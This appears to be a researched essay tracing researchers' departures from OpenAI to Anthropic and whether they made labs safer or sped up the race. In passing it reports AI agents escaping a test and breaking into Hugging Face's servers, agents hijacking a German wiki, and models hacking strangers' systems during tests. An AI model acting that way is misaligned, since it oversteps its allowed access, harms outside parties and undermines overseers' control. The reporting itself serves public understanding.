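# Departures from OpenAI to Anthropic: a check on AI labs or a revolving door?

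## Who left OpenAI for Anthropic, and what reasons did they give?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2020 and early 2021 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues, and the group founded Anthropic. In 2024 Anthropic hired two senior researchers from OpenAI, Jan Leike and John Schulman. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

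People disagree about the effect of these moves. Some think they act as a check on the industry by making labs more careful than they would otherwise be. Anthropic claims that a safety-minded company at the frontier leads rivals to raise their own standards, which it calls a "race to the top". Critics answer that a new lab also gives the old ones another competitor to race against. Others see a revolving door, in which staff circulate between competing AI companies and little else changes. Which view fits depends partly on why people left, and their reasons are harder to establish than the usual summary, "they left over safety", suggests.

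### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI opened in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a single system as capable as any person, and promised to do so safely and for everyone's benefit. Elon Musk, its main financial supporter, left in early 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and so can write and answer questions. Soon after, it released its first commercial product, a service that let outside customers use the model. Training such models takes a great deal of processing power (known as "compute"), which comes from expensive specialised chips. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, needs compute too. So OpenAI had to decide how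 to divide its money and hardware between products and safety, and who would make that decision.

### The founding departure

OpenAI's first public statement on the departures was friendly. In a notice of 29 December, OpenAI (2020) thanked Amodei for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the leavers. At a staff meeting earlier that month, Amodei had thanked Altman and told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. The only reason OpenAI gave for the departures was that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In the same notice, OpenAI said it would bring its own research, product and safety work closer together under Mira Murati. The leavers expected to focus less on products while OpenAI was tying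 its research more closely to them, though nobody described the difference that way at the time.

The staff meeting ended less warmly than the notice implies. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, described it in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) summarize his account in Chinese. Jack Clark, then head of policy, typed "I love you all" into the meeting's chat. Moments later OpenAI removed seven people from the call, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. They had already been using a private Slack group to work out which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many chips they would need.

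According to 量子位, in exit talks nicknamed "The Divorce", the two sides discussed how many employees Amodei could take, how long each side would not poach the other's staff, whether those leaving could take internal research material, and whether either side could criticise the other in public. If they agreed not to, their polite statements in December 2020 are poor evidence of how they felt.

The full group was larger than seven. A forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, used announcements and LinkedIn profiles to list the others: Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Some people who quit that winter went elsewhere. Jacob Jackson had a project of his own, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, announced his exit separately. One commenter wondered what alignment research remained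 at OpenAI, and another replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it.

For the next few years, the founders gave mild explanations for leaving. *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's collected notes, quotes an early press report that attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. It also quotes Daniela Amodei saying in 2022 that the group had wanted to make a "focused kind of research bet" on steerable, interpretable and reliable systems. Fortune (2023) introduced an interview with Dario Amodei by writing that he had quit to build "a more trusted model". The standard account grew out of these explanations and holds that a group that took the dangers of AI very seriously left a lab that was turning commercial.

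### Power, credit and trust

In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin gave a different history from the standard one. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found years of quarrels, many with no obvious connection to safety.

Several of the reasons concerned Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president. In 2018, after Musk left, Dario Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, would not be in charge. Altman agreed. Amodei later learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job, and felt this conflicted with the promise. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Dario Amodei did not want him involved at all, and Daniela Amodei offered to step down as its co-lead rather than let him join.

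Amodei also complained about credit. He told people that Altman underplayed his role, and he got angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman promoted him in late 2019, he was to get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, according to the email to the board, and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The truce lasted a few months. Then, according to Hagey and Jin, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman denied having said it, and the siblings began to shout.

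Other disputes are harder to attribute to ego. In 2017, with Musk's support fading, Brockman and Sutskever worked on a fundraising idea called the "Countries Plan". In 龙's summary of Roose, governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI, on the reasoning that states would eventually take it from a private company anyway. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman had in mind the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, and that Amodei thought this "tantamount to treason" and considered quitting. That December, Amodei wrote to the executives that the plan would feed an arms race and make OpenAI lose its moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

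The Microsoft negotiations led to a similar dispute. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, under which the lab would stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. That would most likely mean the other project acquiring OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no power to veto an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this. This was reportedly one of the moments when Amodei came to believe that Altman was misleading him. Another came during GPT-3's private trial, when Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and later said he had found a longer one.

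In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei's conditions were that he report directly to the board and not have to work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that sorted AI companies into two types. A "market" company expects to improve the world by building and selling products that benefit people, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. He wrote that OpenAI was a market company and that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

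The memo is useful because it dates from the split, before Anthropic had a product or brand to defend, and because it agrees with the one reason OpenAI gave in its notice. The people who left did want a different kind of company. But Amodei's ideal still left a quarter for the market. He had led the work on GPT-3, and his complaint was more about proportion and control than about selling anything.

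Amodei has since put more emphasis on his distrust of OpenAI's leaders. In June 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened, in an interview published as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said there had been valid disagreements on safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it became impossible to continue because he distrusted leaders whose values were not what they claimed, and he cited "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He saw no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He had given much the same account in an earlier interview, which The Decoder summarised as a loss of trust in the leadership's sincerity and not a technical disagreement.

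Altman rejects the charge. Testifying in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI, he disputed the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Brockman came to see a philosophical difference dating back to a 2016 conversation, in which he had argued for telling the whole American public what was coming and Amodei had preferred to tell the government first.

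Sutskever's evidence counts against both Altman and Amodei. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from the same lawsuit, a lawyer asked him about a memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. In it he faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he thought these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted that he did not know them precisely. He was hardly neutral, since he was one of the two people Amodei wanted kept out of charge. Yet he began the same memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had sided against Amodei in 2020, but three years later he was making Amodei's complaint himself. Much of the memo rested on what Murati had told him, and he said under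 oath that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

So safety was a real reason for leaving, but not the only one. Wanting to be invited to the Obama meeting had nothing to do with safety, and Amodei also wanted more of the control over AGI for himself. But whether Microsoft could block a merger with a safer lab was a safety question, and so was whether the man conducting the negotiation was telling the truth about it. If AGI is as dangerous as the founders thought, the character of the person who controls it matters for safety.

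His recent statements also deserve somewhat less weight because he heads a rival company that, Hagey and Jin report, calls its brand strategy the "healthy alternative". They still deserve some weight, since he put his objections to the Countries Plan in writing in December 2017, when he had no rival company to promote.

### Leike's protest

Leike took over alignment at OpenAI just as the Anthropic founders were leaving, and he stayed for more than three years. In July 2023, the company put him and Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team, which was given four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, check it (partly by training deliberately misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them), and then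 run it on a vast scale. Every step would need compute, so the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount".

Less than a year later he resigned. In a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership over the company's core priorities until they reached a breaking point. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quote his appeal to remaining staff to change the culture from within. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever,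 by contrast, had announced his own exit that same week by saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. He later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

Four days after Leike's posts, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its share never came close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. Five of the sources said the problem was worst in the months after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, the staff revolted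 and he returned. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with the standing to win arguments over chips. But another source said the trouble had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Whether this broke OpenAI's promise depends on the terms. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would buy later. The compute was for work on superintelligence alignment over four years, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Spread evenly, the pledge would have come to a little over 4% of the July 2023 total by the time the team closed. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether it meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

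So the fact that the team had not received 20% after ten months proves little. The repeated refusals are stronger evidence, and so is the team's dissolution, because it meant the team could not receive the rest in year four. OpenAI could have spent the compute on alignment elsewhere in the company, but Kahn's sources describe a shortage, and nobody at OpenAI offered figures to contradict them.

Leike also risked losing equity by protesting. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred departing employees from criticising the company and allowed it to take back equity they had already earned. Those who refused to sign could lose that equity too. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork. Even so, Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some of them for fear of losing their equity. People who left quietly under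 such terms may still have been unhappy with the company.

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. The Decoder described the company as probably OpenAI's strongest competitor outside Google. Other people backed up his complaint about compute, the part of his criticism that outsiders could check, though a sceptic could still say that the criticism served his next employer.

### Schulman's quiet exit

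John Schulman, one of OpenAI's eleven co-founders, left for Anthropic in August 2024. In a note to colleagues that he also posted publicly, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, which he could do at Anthropic alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that most interested him. He wrote that he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it, and that his decision was personal.

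That is hard to square with Leike's account of less than three months before. It may be that the leadership found more money for alignment once Leike had embarrassed it, or that Schulman, who had helped to found the place, was being kind. Farewell notes to colleagues are not where people usually air grievances. Still, he could have been polite and simply left the subject out. He chose to address it, and taken at face value his note describes a researcher who preferred one workplace to another. (He left Anthropic as well, early in 2025.)

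The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation: "exit", or leaving, and "voice", or staying to complain. All three departures were exits, but only Leike's was an open protest at the time. The Anthropic founders had complained inside OpenAI for years, but they publicly expressed thanks when they left and gave a harsher account only later. Schulman praised the leadership when he left.

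| Who | Date | Role at OpenAI | Reason stated at the time | Public criticism at the time | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | December 2020 to early 2021 | Vice president of research, with senior research and policy staff | A new project with less product development and more research | None | Founded Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment and co-lead of the Superalignment team | Disagreement with the leadership over core priorities; too little compute | Yes, in posts on X | Anthropic, within two weeks |
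| John Schulman | August 2024 | Co-founder and researcher | A closer focus on alignment and hands-on technical work | None; he praised the leaders' support for alignment | Anthropic |

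## Did the departures make OpenAI and its rivals more careful?

A frontier lab depends on researchers whom any competitor would hire, so losing them can hurt. A researcher who publicly explains why he left, as Leike did, embarrasses the company in front of customers, regulators and the colleagues it wants to keep. Even one who leaves quietly takes his skills with him, and a company that fears losing more safety researchers has a reason to give them the compute and authority they ask for. If those who leave start a stricter lab, customers and governments can ask the other labs why their rules are looser. Anthropic's "race to the top" is a bet on this pressure, which could change even labs that nobody had left.

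Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) suggests a reason the departures might have made OpenAI less careful. It describes Nigeria's state railway, which kept serving shippers badly even though they could send their peanuts by lorry. Hirschman argued that this competition made the service worse, because the shippers who minded bad service most were the first to switch, and they would have complained loudest if they had had no alternative. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway, since the state covered its losses. OpenAI was in a fairly similar position, because some of its most worried researchers left early and investors kept funding it.

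Hirschman also saw that some people cannot escape an organization's effects by leaving it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people educated in public schools. Similarly, researchers who think AI could kill everyone face that risk wherever they work. Hirschman thought such people might do the most good by resigning in protest and continuing to push for change from outside, and he noted how few of the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War had done so.

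OpenAI had internal critics again after the 2020 departures. It hired Leike, and by 2023 it was promising a fifth of its compute to alignment. But when the board fired Altman that November, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. It was the most effective threat to quit in OpenAI's history, and within days it had restored a chief executive the board no longer trusted. Amodei and his colleagues, who had distrusted Altman earlier, had been gone for almost three years. A dozen signatures would hardly have changed the count, but if Amodei had still been research chief and had sided with the board, some of the 700 might have hesitated.

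### What OpenAI changed after Leike left

Altman replied to Leike on X within a day, conceding that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The steps OpenAI then took had several causes.

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team because both its leaders had gone. The company said it would spread the team's work across its research organisation. It put Schulman in charge of alignment, but he left three months later. Leike's exit led fairly directly to the end of the team he had been defending, much as Hirschman would have predicted.

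OpenAI changed its exit agreements because a journalist obtained them. On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the agreements banned former employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, had refused to sign and expected to forfeit equity worth most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised on 18 May. On 22 May Piper published company documents signed by executives, and the next day OpenAI began telling former employees that it released them from the ban. The departures of Leike and Sutskever drew attention to the story, but the pressure on OpenAI came from the documents and from Kokotajlo's willingness to give up the money.

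It is harder to establish why the board created its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced it eleven days after Leike's posts and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. The company did not mention the resignations, but it said it had begun training its next frontier model, which would have been a reason for a review anyway. Altman sat on the committee at first, which made it a weak answer to Leike's accusation that the leadership had neglected safety. It became a stronger one that September, when Altman left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the committee, which could delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the committee keep its authority. Leike's protest probably hastened the committee's creation, but regulators are the main reason it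 would now be hard to abolish.

Leike's most concrete complaint was about compute. OpenAI responded to it in August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge. Altman wrote that the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", which covers far more than aligning superintelligence. He gave no figures that would let outsiders check this. Embarrassment led OpenAI to send former employees a letter within days, but it achieved much less on compute.

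### OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

The fear of losing safety staff seems to have influenced OpenAI even less. When Amodei's group left in 2020, the company said it would bring safety work closer to research and products. After Leike left, it folded his team into research. In July 2026 it merged safety and research again. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

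Merging safety teams into research may help, because safety staff can see new models early and researchers can easily ignore advice from a separate department. But the same executive now answers for both the research and the objections to it. Heidecke had worked at OpenAI since 2021, so his exit after about five years is weak evidence of a protest. Still, the merger suggests that the losses of 2024 did not teach OpenAI to protect the independence of its safety teams.

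A more serious dispute arose in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

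The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

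OpenAI did not say what information they had mishandled, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The company had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shown outside researchers a safety document with the sensitive parts removed, and OpenAI disputed his account.

Although these were dismissals rather than voluntary exits, they matter for Hirschman's alternative to exit, which is staying to complain. That works only if people can complain without losing their jobs, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had chilled open disagreement. If OpenAI was right about the leak, it enforced a rule that most companies have. Even then, colleagues who deal with outside evaluators will probably be more careful about what they pass on.

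### Did rivals copy Anthropic's rules?

The best test of the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, the policies in which labs say what safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks all work in much the same way. The lab names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the lab must add specified protections before going further, and in the strictest versions it must stop until it has them.

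| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven American AI companies make voluntary safety promises to the White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) |
| October 2023 | Leading labs publish safety policies at the British government's request; OpenAI sets up a team to prepare for catastrophic risks |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
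| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on adjusting its safeguards to those of rivals |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 becomes law and obliges large developers to publish frameworks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its unilateral commitment to pause |

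Anthropic published its policy first. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind five months after that, both with policies similar in design to Anthropic's. This order fits Anthropic's story, but others were also pushing the labs in the same direction. The British government asked them to publish their policies before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it listed "responsible capability scaling" first among the practices it recommended. Companies such as Meta produced frameworks later, and the February 2025 deadline in the Seoul promise explains that better than Anthropic's example does.

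METR had also worked on the idea from the beginning, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had left OpenAI the same winter as Amodei's group, and METR's leader, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. The center's staff helped develop the concept of a responsible scaling policy and urged several labs to adopt it. So departures from OpenAI may well have helped produce the frameworks, partly through an evaluator that builds no frontier models of its own.

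Some version of these policies would probably have appeared without Anthropic, since the evaluators had the idea and a government was asking for it, but it would probably have come later or been vaguer. An official can more easily persuade a company to accept limits when a competitor has already published some. There is also a little evidence from what the labs did. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological misuse for a new model in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in July. Each was following its own framework by then, so the two labs may have built models that posed the same danger at about the same time.

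### Copying in the other direction

If labs watch each other's rules, they can also copy a relaxation. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

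Anthropic already had a clause similar to the one critics treated as an OpenAI lapse. A footnote in the 2024 revision of the RSP allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. There is no direct proof that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, and the competition both companies face could have produced both clauses on its own. But if the order of publication is evidence that good rules spread from Anthropic, it is also evidence that this clause did.

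Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its RSP dropped the unilateral commitment to slow or stop. The first version had required the company to pause training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to keep such promises while its competitors raced ahead. He had a point, since a pause by one lab may do little for safety if a less careful one takes the lead. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and it had been the hardest part of the policy to keep. Anthropic is supposed to set the standard for its rivals, but now that its caution depends on what they do, it is harder to tell whether it is leading or following them.

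### Amodei's defence

Amodei gave the fullest recent defence of the race to the top on 21 October 2026, in a long post on X replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) traces their argument to a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted, and to Calvin's complaint that the company's response to the backlash still avoided the main issue.

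*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's nine grievances. Four concerned Anthropic's drive to build faster: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a figure that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned its rules. It had dropped the pause commitment and written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that set no binding rules for models used inside the company. The last three concerned its dealings with government and the public. Anthropic had sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that cases of Claude hacking strangers' systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Someone at the company had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". And the draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

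Amodei called the first four ordinary business and said they came before his September call to slow down. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility and admitted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. One was to delay the wider release of its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had the models in February 2026, but until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. The list also included Anthropic's support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its backing for export controls, a clash with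 the US Department of War, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The expense is good evidence that Anthropic is sincere. But a race to the top also requires rivals to follow, and the list offers weaker evidence of that. Amodei said that Anthropic blocks so much biology that scientists joke about it, and that competitors sometimes use this as a selling point against it, so in this case they are profiting from its caution rather than copying it. Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. SB 53 is the best example on the list because it legally binds every large developer, whether or not they would choose to follow Anthropic.

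Amodei also argued that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier. He may be right, since rivals and governments take less notice of a lab with a poor model. But staying at the frontier requires the chips and research spending at the top of Calvin's list. They are therefore part of the strategy, and calling them ordinary business does not fully answer Calvin.

### Coxon's resignation

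On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. He was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument carefully. He called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake, and said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. His departure is close to what Hirschman meant by resigning in protest. His criticism is also harder to dismiss than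 Leike's, since he had no new employer to serve and blamed his old ones equally. He did not work on safety, so his departure did not reduce the safety staff.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

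On 12 September Amodei published a three-part plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he wanted every frontier lab to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, companies in democracies to agree on standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately adopted the first measure on its own and let the evaluators publish without its editorial control. paddo quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

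*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the plan. By 9 October OpenAI had promised to let in outside safety monitors too, and the three researchers it had fired were urging it to keep that promise. OpenAI may end up matching Anthropic's standard, though the promise is much easier to make than to carry out. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

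Coxon deserves only part of the credit for this. Amodei said he also acted when he did because models were increasingly able to help build their successors and because there had been a run of safety incidents, some at Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and researchers later found that others had hijacked a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during tests. Both companies had paused some evaluations over the summer, before Coxon resigned. A plan to give outsiders permanent access also probably took more than four days to prepare.

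The surge in public attention is easier to attribute to Coxon. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that it began with his posts, though the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Coxon may also have affected when Amodei published and how warmly Amodei's rivals replied. But Sanders had called for AI safeguards before Coxon resigned, and Amodei had been warning about the pace of AI for years.

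## Did the departures speed up the race?

Some critics think Anthropic's founders sped up the technology they feared. A new lab needs models good enough to attract customers, and once it has such models, its rivals work faster to stay ahead, which leaves alignment researchers less time. Anthropic could have made other labs more careful and still have done harm on balance, if the lost time mattered more than the added caution.

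### The launch of ChatGPT

The critics' best evidence dates from November 2022. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, cites four people familiar with the events. They said OpenAI had at one point considered releasing a chat-based assistant alongside its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it became the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

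GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until then, the chatbot would have appeared about three and a half months later than it did, or four if the launch had slipped to the end of the month. This estimate is rough because officials had only discussed a March launch, and they might have delayed it further if they had seen no rival coming.

Other accounts explain the timing differently. A Forbes article of February 2023, quoted by Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on assistants for particular fields. It reversed that decision in November because the assistants had not caught on inside the company and because tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a surge of activity in AI. Brockman similarly told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that OpenAI lacked the right data to train its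 expert bots and released ChatGPT almost as a "Hail Mary". The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book about OpenAI, does describe the rumour about Anthropic.

These accounts are compatible. The trouble with the expert bots explains why OpenAI went back to a general chatbot, and the rumour explains the two-week deadline. Brockman was speaking on the record soon after the launch and had little reason to credit a competitor. Reuters' sources were anonymous and spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were openly feuding. But Stable Diffusion had nothing to do with Anthropic, and OpenAI was also raising money that winter, though it called the timing a coincidence. OpenAI would probably have hurried somewhat even without Anthropic, so Anthropic may not account for the whole four months.

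A four-month change in one product's release date also doesn't mean that AI progress shifted by four months. Testers had tried the chatbot well before the public did, and by January 2023 OpenAI was already testing GPT-4. The launch may have slowed research for a while. According to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), OpenAI moved some of ChatGPT's load onto its training supercomputer, and work on GPT-4 became a lower priority.

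ChatGPT mattered more for the money and alarm that followed. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and venture capital firms rushed to buy OpenAI shares. If ChatGPT started the boom, then launching it four months early could have brought later models forward by about four months too. It seems unlikely to have brought them forward by years, since OpenAI would probably have launched a chatbot built on the stronger GPT-4 in 2023 anyway.

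### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had not released anything when Altman gave his order. It had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but, as it later explained, kept it from the public to do safety research. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, and her co-authors praised this delay in a 2023 paper. The delay was a sacrifice because OpenAI got the first major consumer success, and Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic spent about three years catching up.

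The delay did not slow OpenAI down, though. A rumour of a competing chatbot was enough to make Altman hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers an explanation. In its model, each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as the total danger does not depend on how many there are. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months, and a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. Those totals depend heavily on the assumptions, but the weakness of unilateral restraint fits what happened in 2022.

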